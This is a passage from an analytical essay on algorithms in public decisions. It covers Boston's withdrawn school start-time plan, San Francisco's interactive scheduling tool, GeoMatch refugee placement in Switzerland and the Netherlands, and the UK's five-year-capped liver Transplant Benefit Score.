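The objectives came from a public consultation that began in 2016. The aims were to have more high school students start after 8:00 and fewer elementary pupils finish after 4:00, give priority to schools with many special-needs pupils, and move money saved on buses into classrooms, all equitably. In December 2017 the Boston School Committee, which governs the district, voted unanimously that future timetables should optimise these criteria. Under the proposed times, the share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* puts the further saving at $12 million a year, while an earlier paper by the same team puts it at up to $18 million. Both figures are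 forecasts, because the district never put the timetable into effect.

The plan also looked fair by the district's measure. In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Ellen Goodman reports that around 54% of pupils in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old timetable, that was the most common slot only for white pupils.

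### The protests

In early December the district published new start times for every school, nine months before they were due to take effect. About 85% of schools would start at a different time, with a median change of one hour. WBUR counted 17 schools, mostly for younger children, that would open at least two hours earlier. Mendell Elementary would send its pupils home at 1:55 instead of 4:10, leaving working parents to find and pay for an afternoon of care. The Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other children, would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30, although the district had promised exceptions for schools like it. One Henderson family already needed almost two hours to get a three-year-old with a feeding tube and a walker out of the house.

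An online petition against the plan gathered more than 8,000 signatures, and parents came to a School Committee meeting with signs such as "Families over algorithms". The NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice, both civil rights groups, also opposed the plan. They argued that lower-income households had less flexibility and would find it hard to adjust. The district withdrew the plan on 22 December 2017. Its superintendent, Tommy Chang, wrote to families that the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", GBH reported.

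### Why Boston's plan failed

Some of the opposition surely came from advantaged families protecting their good start times. Members of the MIT team noticed that most critics at the meeting came from wealthier parts of the city, and Bertsimas later said that parents whose children lose out find it hard "to see the big picture", according to K-12 Dive. But this doesn't explain the objection from civil rights groups, which also exposes a gap in the district's idea of fairness. Even if good start times are shared equally, a parent on a fixed shift can't rearrange the morning as easily as one who sets their own hours.

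Others blame the consultation. Its 17 meetings and other outreach reached about 10,000 people, but it asked them mainly about general aims. Many supported more sleep for teenagers before they knew what it would mean for their own child's school. Goodman adds that families had no chance to try out the model. She quotes Joichi Ito, an MIT professor, who thinks people would have agreed that the new schedule was better on the whole if they had understood what the algorithm was optimising. He may be right, but a parent could agree with that and still refuse a 7:15 start. Goodman concedes that too many families might have rejected the plan however well the district explained it.

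The best-supported explanation is that the objective left out disruption. MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* notes that the plan did not account for whether parents could get to work on time or manage several children's schedules. Chang's letter attributed the withdrawal to disruption, and *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* cites the size of the changes. Poor consultation helps explain why nobody corrected the omission before the times came out.

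The team had studied which start times families preferred, which is different from how hard a change would be for them. A family may dislike its current start time but still have arranged work, childcare and a second child's school run around it. In the district's survey, families and staff tended to favour starts between 8:00 and 8:30, but opinions differed widely even within single schools. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that each extra point of satisfaction with start times could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars.

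Boston's model could have included the disruption caused by changing start times. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018) treats the number of minutes by which a school's start time moves as a harm, and compares timetables that minimize the total harm with others that minimize the worst harm to any school. Suppose one plan moves a single school by 120 minutes and another moves six schools by 25 minutes each. The first has the lower total, 120 minutes against 150, but the second moves no school by more than 25 minutes. Boston's formula could also have penalized plans that widened the gap between the start times of two schools with many siblings split between them. Adding any such term involves a trade-off. Goodman points out that more stability would have meant less equity, because the existing times were unequal.

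Distrust of a computed answer is the weakest of the explanations, because the district dropped the timetable but kept the routing software from the same team. Some distrust certainly existed, and one Henderson parent asked whether anybody had stopped to think about what kind of school it was. By 2019 the routing software was in its third year. Route Fifty (2019) describes it as routing the whole system at once and giving human routers a base to adjust. Those employees still tracked late buses and dealt with drivers, principals and parents. A new superintendent complained that year about persistent lateness, but the routes met far less resistance than the timetable had.

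A new bus route usually changes less of a family's day than a new school timetable, and a route manager can move a stop without disrupting the whole city. A single school's bell time is harder to contest because an exception may force a change at another school, as with Elm and Fir. The district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools but, as WBUR observed, did not offer to recompute a single school's schedule.

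The computation did give Boston a better understanding of its schools. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) argues that the algorithm intensified the conflict by making the choices stark, and that few parents had thought about how high school start times affected teenagers' sleep. The old timetable was no easier to justify, but it had been in place for decades, so families rarely had to ask why their school opened when it did.

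### San Francisco's spreadsheet

In December 2020 the operations chief of the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) contacted Delarue. California had passed a law in 2019 requiring high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00, and the district did not comply. It had 133 schools and, before the pandemic, as many as 19 different start times. Delarue worked on the problem with Martin, his colleague from Boston, and Zhen Lian, now at Yale.

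The three researchers describe the work in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. Officials understood the district's needs but could not solve the scheduling problem, while the researchers could solve it but did not understand the needs. If each new request has to go to the researchers and come back as a finished timetable, both teams spend much of their time waiting. The researchers conclude from a simple mathematical model of two such teams that making them less dependent on each other helps more than making either one faster.

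So the researchers gave the officials a tool to use on their own. They replaced Boston's detailed estimate of bus costs with a much simpler approximation and looked for schedules that protected the transport budget, even if they weren't the cheapest. This cut the time to produce a schedule from 30 minutes to tens of seconds, Delarue told UVA Darden, the business school where he teaches. The researchers narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good schedules and built a Google spreadsheet in which officials could tick boxes for the constraints they wanted and see the best options that remained.

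With such a tool, an official can make a request, see how it affects bus costs and other schools, and then keep, soften or drop it. The officials kept revising the objective in this way while the software searched for schedules. People often discover what they want only when they see a proposal that lacks it. The final schedule, for example, aligned the closing times of many neighbouring elementary schools so that teachers could train together, a benefit that a model of bus costs alone would not have included.

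Martin has since explored whether language models could make such tools easier to use. Drossman and colleagues built an AI agent that discusses a simplified ten-school version of the San Francisco problem and computes schedules during the conversation. They tested it in nearly 3,500 conversations with other language models playing principals, parents and officials. The agent found the schedule its partner valued most in 65% of full conversations, compared with 17% when it had only one exchange. But each simulated person had fixed preferences, written in advance as a mathematical function. The test therefore shows that conversation can draw out hidden preferences, but not whether real people would change their minds, or how a principal and a parent who want different things would settle on one schedule.

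### The new schedule and how families responded

By April 2021 San Francisco had set new start times, and from August every school was to open at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Of the 127 schools covered in the announcement (SFUSD, 2021), 48 kept their start time and only 15 moved by an hour or more, whereas the median change in Boston's plan was an hour. The district expected to save about $3 million a year on transport. The researchers later put the annual saving at more than $5 million.

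SFUSD kept the schedule, with some adjustments. Three K–8 schools moved to 9:30 a year later, and the district still lists the same three start times for 2026–27.

In spring 2022 the district surveyed families and staff. *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, which publishes the researchers' journal, reports that a majority of nearly 28,000 families and staff approved of the changes. Patel's *Surprise?* (2023), a student's analysis of the survey, reports more mixed results. It covers 6,304 responses, so the 28,000 may be the number of people who received the survey. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. Parents whose school had their first-choice time averaged 4.09, compared with 2.73 for second choice and 1.84 for third. African American respondents averaged 2.98 and Asian respondents 3.41.

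Families therefore judged the schedule largely by whether it suited them, much as in Boston, but in San Francisco more of them were content than not. The survey covered only elementary and K–8 schools (SFUSD, 2022), so it left out the high school families whom the law was meant to help. Without a similar survey from before the change, nobody can tell whether satisfaction rose or fell.

### Comparing the two cities

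Drossman and colleagues state that Boston's attempt failed because people felt excluded, and that San Francisco shows the value of letting the people affected control the optimisation. The comparison can't establish this. The law required San Francisco to change its times, whereas Boston could cancel its plan and carry on as before. San Francisco's pupils had also been learning from home, and its schools hadn't used their old schedules in over a year, so families had fewer settled routines to defend. Its changes were smaller too. In these conditions, a conventionally designed timetable might also have succeeded. Much of the evidence for the method also comes from its inventors.

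Officials in both cities compared computed options, so the methods also differed less sharply than they might seem to. In Boston, the MIT team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district chose among several scenarios. San Francisco's officials could run the comparisons themselves within seconds and add a constraint as soon as they noticed one was missing. That probably made it easier to catch an omission like Boston's, though officials might still not have looked for it.

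The two cases show that a community can delegate the search for a timetable and still choose the objective itself. It is less clear how much say San Francisco families had in that choice. Drossman and colleagues list parents and principals among those who used the interactive tools, but *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* refers to policymakers, and the district's survey of families came a year after the decision. Officials gained more control over the computation, but parents gained more say only to the extent that those officials knew and represented what parents wanted.

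## Placing refugees by predicted employment

Parents in Boston and San Francisco could petition their school district or vote for other politicians. Asylum seekers usually have no vote in the country that decides where they will live, and many had almost no choice about where to live even before software was involved. Delegating that decision therefore takes little say away from them. Whether they gain from it depends on what the software is designed to optimize and whether its predictions are accurate.

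### Assignment by quota

Switzerland's State Secretariat for Migration (SEM) divides asylum seekers among the country's 26 cantons, or states, in proportion to each canton's population, without considering where a particular person might find work. Refugees and some asylum seekers may work only in their assigned canton, according to Swissinfo's *Researchers say algorithms could help match refugees to jobs*. The Immigration Policy Lab (IPL), a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, notes that people with "subsidiary protection", who may stay without full refugee status, must remain in their assigned canton for at least five years.

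Researchers usually call this baseline random, but that is only roughly right. Since 2019, software called eSyVAS has proposed a canton for each person. Herrmann, Zogg and Lutz examined it for the Swiss parliament in *Analyse des Algorithmus und seiner Nutzung zur Verteilung der Asylsuchenden* (2024). The software is designed to spread total numbers, certain nationalities, unaccompanied minors and medical cases evenly, but it ignores relatives already living in Switzerland, whom the law requires SEM to consider. Staff overrode or corrected 62% of the proposals, and nearly half of the overrides concerned births or family members. So officials did use some judgement, but little of it seems to have been about where each person would do well.

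The law requires SEM to weigh the person's interests as well as the canton's, according to the Parliamentary Control of the Administration (2024), which evaluates federal offices for parliament. In practice, a personal wish has little influence. One man asked for the canton of Bern because his brother lived there, and SEM told him that in principle only members of the nuclear family could ask to be together. A court upheld his assignment to Aargau, according to a judgment in the legal database Omnilex (2025). Another judgment in Omnilex holds that SEM must respond specifically to such a request rather than send a standard form. An asylum seeker can therefore demand reasons, but has only a narrow claim to be placed in a particular canton.

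In the United States, nine voluntary agencies place refugees. Their officers choose a location before the refugee arrives, without interviewing them, based mainly on which local offices have room. Refugees with family in the country normally go to live near their relatives.

### From predictions to placements

*Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) proposed using these agencies' records to place refugees where they are likely to find work. GeoMatch, the IPL's tool based on this method, works in three steps.

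The software first predicts each person's chance of employment in every possible location. It fits a separate statistical model for each location, using the age, gender, origin, language and other characteristics of refugees who went there, and whether they found work. Separate models can capture how a characteristic matters more in some places than in others. French-speaking African refugees, for instance, gained more from their French in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones.

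Families stay together, so the next step turns individual predictions into one score per family. If a_ij is the predicted chance that person i finds work in place j, the score of family g in that place is

y_gj = 1 − Π_i∈g (1 − a_ij).

Each town's score is the chance that at least one family member finds work there, assuming that one member's success doesn't affect another's. Suppose a husband and wife have chances of 40% and 20% in one town, and 50% and 5% in another. The first town scores 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52 and the second 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525. The second town scores slightly higher, although the wife would be much less likely to find work there and the couple's expected number of jobs would be lower, at 0.55 instead of 0.60. Bansak and colleagues also tested other ways of combining the predictions, including a simple average, which would favour the first town. The choice of method determines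 how much a second earner's prospects count.

Finally, the software assigns families to locations so that the average score is as high as possible and no location receives more cases than it can take. Because places are limited, maximizing the average can leave some people worse off. In a hypothetical case, Amal and Bilal each arrive alone, and two cantons have one place each. Amal has a 60% chance of finding work in the northern canton and 50% in the southern one, while Bilal has 50% in the north and 20% in the south. Both would do better in the north. Sending Amal there yields 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 expected jobs, and sending Bilal there yields 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The software therefore sends Bilal north, which raises his chance by 30 percentage points and lowers Amal's by 10. If a coin toss had decided who went north, Amal's average chance would have been 55% instead of 50%.

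On Raz's account, an authority has to help a person act on reasons she already has. If Amal mainly wants a job, this placement fails that test, and its defenders would have to argue instead that Bilal's greater gain justifies her loss. Amal also couldn't understand the decision from her own file alone, because it depended on Bilal's. If she appealed and won, he would lose his place, much as an exception for one Boston school could force a change at another.

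Placing refugees is harder in practice because officials don't know who will come next month. The Dutch version of GeoMatch simulates future arrivals from past data and accounts for the chance that one of them might need a place more. A refugee may therefore go to her second-best region so that a place in her best one stays open for a hypothetical later arrival.

### What the tests on past arrivals found

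Bansak and colleagues tested the method on historical records from both countries. The Swiss data covered 22,159 refugees with subsidiary protection who arrived between 1999 and 2013. They fitted the models to the earlier years and then reassigned 888 people from 2013, keeping the number of cases in each canton unchanged. Third-year employment was 15% under the actual assignment and an estimated 26% under the computed one, a relative gain of about 73%. In the American test, they reassigned 919 refugees from the third quarter of 2016, and estimated employment 90 days after arrival rose from 34% to 48%, a relative gain of about 41%.

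These tests were backtests, in which nobody was actually moved, so the higher employment figures are the models' estimates of what would have happened if people had been placed differently. The Swiss data suit a backtest unusually well because nobody had sent the most employable people to the most promising cantons, so differences in employment between cantons probably reflect the places themselves. The researchers also checked the predictions against records they had held back from the models.

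A backtest can still exaggerate the gain, because every prediction contains some error and software that picks the highest prediction will tend to pick one that is too high. Suppose a woman has a 20% chance of finding work in each of the 26 cantons, but the estimates are off by up to eight points either way. The highest could be 28%, and the backtest would then count a gain of eight points that doesn't exist. Checking the predictions for people in the places where they lived doesn't remove this problem, because the problem comes from choosing among the estimates afterwards.

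The test also assumes that sending refugees to a town doesn't affect the job market there. If the software sends 40 cooks to a town because earlier cooks found work there, they may compete for the same few jobs. Conditions also change over time, including who arrives. *Using Machine Learning To Help Refugees Succeed* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, contrasts the Africans and Middle Easterners who came to Europe eight years earlier with the Ukrainians who came later. The GeoMatch team has tried to keep its predictions accurate despite such changes, but only later results can show whether it succeeded.

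Bansak and colleagues report that predicted chances of employment rose across the whole range, from the least to the most employable refugees. But this is a comparison of the two distributions, not of each person's chances, so someone in Amal's position could still lose while the people around her gained more.

### The Swiss trial

The researchers wrote that a randomised trial would be the ideal test, and SEM agreed to run one. Swissinfo reported that the original plan was to place 1,000 asylum seekers with the algorithm and another 1,000 at random. AlgorithmWatch CH's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023) dates the pilot from 2018, but Stanford HAI says that testing began in 2020. For about half of the asylum seekers in the trial, GeoMatch recommends a canton based on predicted employment after three years, and placement officers decide whether to follow the recommendation. The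 other asylum seekers go through the usual procedure. Each canton's quota stays the same.

Because the trial assigns recommendations at random, a difference in employment between the groups would show the system's effect in practice, including when officers disregard its advice, which the backtest left out. With 1,000 people in each group, a rise from 15% to 26% would be easy to detect. The trial could miss a rise a third as large, which would still help many people.

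The pilot's results do not appear to have been published as of October 2026. In November 2023 Stanford HAI said the pilot was ongoing and the team had to wait for the three-year outcomes. The evaluation by Herrmann and colleagues did not include the pilot's results. In a statement that AlgorithmWatch CH added in 2024, the Swiss justice minister, Beat Jans, defended the project and cited ETH Zurich's prediction that employment would rise significantly. The public case for the system therefore still rests on forecasts, eight years after the first study.

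Even after a successful trial, officials might not know why some people do better in certain places. Bansak and colleagues consider this an advantage, since policymakers can benefit from the patterns without paying to find out what causes them. But if refugees succeed in one canton because its resettlement office is good, it would be more useful to know that and copy the office elsewhere. Wider use could also make the patterns harder to learn. Once the software stops sending Somali nurses to a canton, there is no new evidence about how they would do there. Placing a small share of people at random would keep that evidence coming, but those people would be less likely to find work.

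### The Dutch pilot and its critics

The Dutch baseline involved more human judgement. Before 2016, the authorities generally placed refugees by municipal population. Since then, staff of the Central Agency for the Reception of Asylum Seekers (COA) have interviewed people who receive a residence permit and recommended one of 35 labour market regions for each. They consider job opportunities, close relatives, medical advice and softer factors such as extended family. COA began the GeoMatch project with the IPL in 2021, hoping to raise employment in the first year by four percentage points, an increase of about a third. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Promising Link with GeoMatch* (2024) still listed the tool as "in development" in August 2024.

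For *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (2026), Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues investigated the pilot with journalists from the investigative news outlet Follow the Money. They obtained 35 documents through freedom-of-information requests between 2023 and 2025. They used close reading, a method from literary studies that looks at how a text frames its subject and what it leaves out. They concentrated on COA's project plan, the IPL's technical documentation and an audit by the consultancy Deloitte. They did not interview refugees or caseworkers, so their findings describe how the process is supposed to run, which may differ from how people use it.

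Under the official procedure, a COA employee still interviews the refugee, then receives three regions from GeoMatch and writes a recommendation. The employee may add up to three more regions, and a separate decision-maker chooses from the combined list. COA agreed with the IPL not to show employees which factors drive the predictions. The documentation says that focusing on individual predictions would give an incomplete picture of what COA wants to achieve. Amal's case shows that this is true, but it is a reason to explain the whole calculation rather than withhold part of it.

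Alajak and colleagues argue that employees therefore can't challenge the software's reasoning or explain it to refugees. Work instructions give no clear guidance on what to tell refugees. COA says on its website that a computer system estimates their chances of finding work, but gives little detail about how the system reaches its results or whether anyone can opt out. Refugees have no direct part in the final choice, and the decision-maker can override a request to live near relatives even when the interviewer supports it. Some of these limits probably existed before GeoMatch, and the study doesn't compare how often refugees got a placement changed under the old and new procedures.

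Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, a public summary of the research, states that human oversight has been "eliminated altogether". The workflow described in the article doesn't support this, since two people can still depart from GeoMatch's suggestions. But an interviewer who can't see the reasons for a suggestion has little basis for rejecting it, and the documents don't show how often anyone does.

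COA presents the system's transparency as a benefit mainly for municipalities, which can see measurable criteria for the people they receive. The Swiss government, the Federal Council, reasoned similarly about the older quota software in May 2025. It considered more transparency unnecessary because SEM regularly communicates with the cantons, according to *Federal Council adopts position on Council of States report*, a summary by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). In both countries, the authorities that receive refugees get the explanations, and the refugees learn much less.

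### Does GeoMatch discriminate?

Alajak and colleagues also warn of discrimination. Faulty risk models had recently led authorities in the same country to accuse thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The researchers collected rankings of the factors that most influenced predictions in each region. Age, country of origin, language, sex, marital status and the date of assignment tended to rank high, while work experience in particular industries ranked low. A consultancy had already cautioned in a risk assessment that language and country of birth can act as proxies for ethnicity.

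These rankings show that the software relies on sensitive characteristics, but not how those characteristics affect placements. If men were 10 percentage points more likely to find work in every region, sex would rank high everywhere but wouldn't change where the software sent anyone. Sex affects placements only if the gap differs between regions. The researchers also note that "male" appears in the rankings and "female" does not, but a model normally needs only one variable to record both. To find out who gains and loses, someone would have to compare placements with and without these characteristics, which Alajak and colleagues suggest for future work.

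They also expect that people with weak prospects will end up in weak regions. This can happen if, for example, Amal's chances are 60% in the north and 30% in the south, and Bilal's are 20% and 10%, because sending Bilal south gives the best total. With the earlier numbers, however, Bilal got the better place even though his chances were lower than Amal's in both cantons. The better region goes to whoever gains more from it, and the documents don't establish which pattern is more common among real refugees.

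Projections in the IPL's documentation suggest that COA could reduce the risk by leaving sensitive predictors such as religion and ethnicity out of the model, and still keep about 85% of the savings. The IPL projected savings of €5.3 million a year with those predictors and €4.5 million without them, from lower welfare spending and higher tax revenue. Alajak and colleagues, however, take the difference as a sign that ethnic profiling is central to the business case.

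According to the study, GeoMatch's director and COA employees answered questions at an event in 2025, but neither the study nor the university's summary includes their response to the findings. According to an earlier account from Stanford HAI, the developers insist that placement officers should make the final decisions, and they have built versions that let an agency set minimum employment levels for particular groups, such as women or people from one country. Utrecht University reports that COA still intends to use the system on a large scale.

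### Employment and what refugees want

Governments have practical reasons to choose employment as the objective: they already record it, it reduces welfare spending, and most refugees of working age need an income. But how they measure employment affects which placements count as successful. The Dutch system counts a placement as successful if the person has any job, even for a single day, in the first 12 months after moving into municipal housing. A nurse's placement therefore counts as a failure if she spends that year learning Dutch and getting her diploma recognised without taking even a brief job packing boxes.

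*Place Matters*, a University of Chicago paper, also criticises GeoMatch for concentrating on short-term employment. Bansak and colleagues had already argued that early work often predicts later work. In their Swiss data, people with a job at the end of the first year were 43 percentage points more likely to have one at the end of the third. This supports using early employment to forecast later employment, but it doesn't show whether the work is well paid, secure or suited to the person.

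The Dutch data also exclude refugees who moved to another region, because the developers couldn't tell which region to attribute their outcomes to. About 20% of refugees in the Netherlands relocate, some presumably because their first placement was bad. Leaving them out removes some of the best evidence of what refugees themselves want.

Bansak and colleagues suggest including preferences by maximising a weighted average of predicted employment and the refugee's own choice. Suppose Amal wants to go north and Bilal wants to go south, where he has a cousin. Each scores one point for being sent to the preferred canton and none for the other. Sending both where they want to go yields 0.8 expected jobs and two points, and the opposite assignment yields 1.0 jobs and no points. If preferences carry more than one eleventh of the weight, both go where they want, with 0.2 fewer expected jobs. Someone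 would still have to choose the weight, and quotas would disappoint many people at any weight.

New arrivals may also know little about the places where they could live. In Canada, the IPL has explored using predictions to draw immigrants' attention to places beyond the well-known big cities. Alajak and colleagues would accept this kind of voluntary guidance if it were fully explained. Match'In and Re:Match, two other tools being piloted, start from refugees' preferences and look for suitable locations.

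COA's interviewers already ask about relatives and ties to a region, so the agency could record preferences without a new procedure. It could also show people their predicted chances of finding work in several regions and let them rank the regions before the software assigns anyone. Refugees would then have more say than under either the quota or the caseworker, though the software would still do the matching.

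## Allocating donor livers in the United Kingdom

When placement software sends one refugee to a promising canton, somebody else loses the place, but a patient who loses out on a donor liver may die. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, 781 people were on the UK's liver transplant list at the end of March 2025. In 2023, BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that 69 people had died in the previous year before they could get a liver.

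Some patients will have to wait under any allocation rule while livers are scarce, but some of this scarcity is avoidable. In the year to March 2025, surgeons transplanted only 309 of the 727 livers donated after the donor's heart had stopped, largely because of fears about damage. NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* cites an estimate that better preservation could allow around 150 more transplants a year.

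### From local choice to a national ranking

Before 2018, each donor hospital belonged to the zone of one transplant centre, which usually got the first offer of a liver if no emergency patient needed it. The centre then chose which patient would receive it, according to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Doctors chose mostly by need, which they estimated from a few blood tests using a formula called UKELD. A patient's chances of a transplant therefore depended partly on which of the seven centres was treating her and who else was on its list. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that doctors traditionally made such decisions without much formal reasoning or accountability.

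A national ranking needed an explicit objective, and the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three that the health service considered. Ranking by need puts the sickest first, so fewer people die waiting. Ranking by utility favours those who will live longest with the new liver. Ranking by benefit combines the two by favouring those whose lives the transplant will extend the most. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that a working group recommended ranking by benefit in November 2014. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that supported this choice, in which ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life.

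### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

The National Liver Offering Scheme began on 20 March 2018. It covers livers from donors who died of brain injury, which have since accounted for about three quarters of transplants from deceased donors. Emergency patients and a few other groups come first. A random draw sends about one in ten of the remaining livers to people with less common conditions, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time. The rest go to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, whom the scheme ranks by their Transplant Benefit Score.

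The score draws on 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, as *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* notes. Let S_T(t) be the predicted chance that a patient is alive t years after receiving this particular liver, and S_W(t) the chance that she is alive after t years without a transplant. Her score is then

∫₀⁵ S_T(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_W(t) dt.

Each integral gives the number of years she can expect to live out of the next five, so the score is the extra time she can expect from a transplant in that period. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the two statistical models, fitted to national transplant records, that supply the predictions.

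The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Her doctors can decline the liver if they think it unsuitable, and then the next patient gets an offer. One patient received 34 offers in seven and a half years. But doctors who think a patient's score is too low can't move that patient up the ranking.

### What the five-year cap hides

Suppose a donor liver would suit either of two patients, Nadia, 28, and Peter, 64. Without a transplant, Nadia can expect to live for 2 years and Peter for 1.5, and neither would survive beyond five years. The table shows how many years each would gain from the transplant, depending on how many years the calculation covers.

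| Period counted | Nadia, 28 | Peter, 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.6 − 2.0 = 2.6 | 4.4 − 1.5 = 2.9 |
| 10 years | 8.8 − 2.0 = 6.8 | 7.4 − 1.5 = 5.9 |
| Whole life | 30 − 2.0 = 28 | 12 − 1.5 = 10.5 |

The actual score counts only the first five years, so Peter gets the liver, although Nadia would gain nearly three times as many years from it. With a transplant, both would probably still be alive after five years. Their scores therefore differ mainly because of how long each could survive without one, and here Nadia's youth counts against her.

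Offering Peter the liver may still be right. He is likely to die sooner, and if another suitable liver arrives in time for Nadia, both can live. But more patients like Peter may keep joining the list, keeping Nadia behind them until she is too ill for surgery.

Removing the cap would create a different problem, because a score that counted whole lifetimes would rank most patients of Peter's age behind most patients of Nadia's and would depend on forecasts thirty years ahead. Choosing the period therefore means judging how to weigh one patient's urgent need against another's longer future. But Narayanan and colleagues show that the developers chose five years because they had the data for it. The FCC's interference limit was a similar shortcut, though it seems to have done little harm.

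Narayanan and colleagues point out that the cap also made the score mostly a measure of need. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so most groups can expect to live about 4.5 of those years. The score subtracts expected survival without a transplant from this nearly constant figure, so it mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a transplant. The working group had passed over need in favour of benefit, the scheme's stated objective.

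### Deaths before and after 2018

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) compares the scheme with the earlier system. Under the earlier system, 10.9% of the 2,808 adults who joined the non-emergency list in the three years to March 2017 died or became too ill to stay on it within a year. Under the current scheme, 8.6% of the 6,238 who joined between March 2018 and September 2024 did, which is about 23 fewer people in every thousand.

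The improvement was greatest in the scheme's first year, when the figure was only 6%. After two years on the list the difference is smaller, with 12.9% dead or removed before the change and 11.1% since. Among people who joined in 2022/23 the share was 12%, which is within the old range. The share of patients who got a transplant within a year also fell, from 71% in 2016/17 to 61% in 2023/24.

These figures can't isolate the effect of the score. The same reform replaced regional offers with national ones, and the pandemic interrupted the scheme for over three months in 2020. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that any lives saved came from judging need better, or from sending livers to very ill patients in regions that had been short of them. Survival one year after a transplant hasn't changed significantly, so the scheme doesn't seem to have reduced deaths on the waiting list by giving livers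 to people who soon died anyway.

The evidence on years of life is weaker. Like the simulations, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* predicted that the reform would increase the years gained from transplanted livers. But the ninety-month review follows patients for only one year after a transplant, and most of the years Nadia would gain come much later.

### Younger patients and patients with cancer

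The BBC found that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that difficult decisions were unavoidable and that the system was saving lives. Younger people can often survive longer without a transplant, so their longer wait doesn't prove that the score is unfair. The website agediscrimination.info points out that they also waited longer before 2018. After the change, livers moved from younger to older patients and death rates became more equal across age groups, which a defender could count as a gain in fairness.

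A 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues in The Lancet Healthy Longevity provides stronger evidence against the score. It found that the score predicted more benefit for some older patients who weren't ill enough to qualify for the waiting list than for many younger patients with severe disease. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, quotes this result. Peter's greater urgency can justify putting him ahead of Nadia, but a man who doesn't yet need a transplant has no comparable claim to priority.

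*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) showed a different problem for patients with liver cancer. The score predicted that they would survive longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues offer a likely explanation. The developers had fitted one set of models to patients with cancer and another to patients without. If the cancer patients in the data were younger or healthier in other ways, the models fitted to them would predict longer survival for anyone. Each model could look reasonable on its own, and the implausible result appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both.

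In the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score. Some clinicians still defended it, including Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023), who replied to the critics in The Lancet with *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Prasad and colleagues argue that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and can do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may be a reason to let some cancer patients wait, but it doesn't mean that cancer predicts longer survival.

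### A public formula with hidden effects

In November 2023 the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. According to Narayanan and colleagues, she learned by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. Her doctors didn't understand even the basics of how the score worked and couldn't override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, it repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

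She came to understand the score through a web calculator built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team. Anyone could enter a patient's details and see the score and how it changed with age. In the same newspaper article, Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, said that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

All of this happened with a public formula and ordinary regression models, whose weights a statistician can read. In *Communicating the complexity of the transplant benefit score*, PSC Support and its partners, citing Berry and Kotha (2024), complained that patients still couldn't tell how much each factor counted. Even a list of the weights would not have told Nadia her rank, which depends on how 28 factors combine and on who else is waiting. Official explanations emphasised the list of factors, which doesn't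 include the cap because the cap is part of the definition of what the models predict.

The effects of a formula can be much easier to explain than the formula itself. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The group needed to know only what the score measured to see this. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why nobody acted on the warning, but suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the effect was. Publishing a table of scores for typical patients of different ages before the launch would have made the severity hard to miss.

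### Ten years from warning to redesign

The people running the scheme did correct some faults. Doctors had monitored it from the start, and in October 2022, four and a half years after the launch, NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models to correct the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was already in hospital. Neither change removed the five-year cap. Patients, outside researchers and journalists did most to draw attention to the disadvantage faced by the young, and NHS Blood and Transplant then reviewed the whole scheme.

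According to *NLOS*, PSC Support's response to the draft review of September 2025, the reviewers proposed a simpler score based openly on need, with age no longer being an unadjusted factor. They also recommended an appeals process and a calculator that would let people work out their own priority. The charity, which represents people with a bile duct disease often diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, welcomed these proposals but objected that some adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

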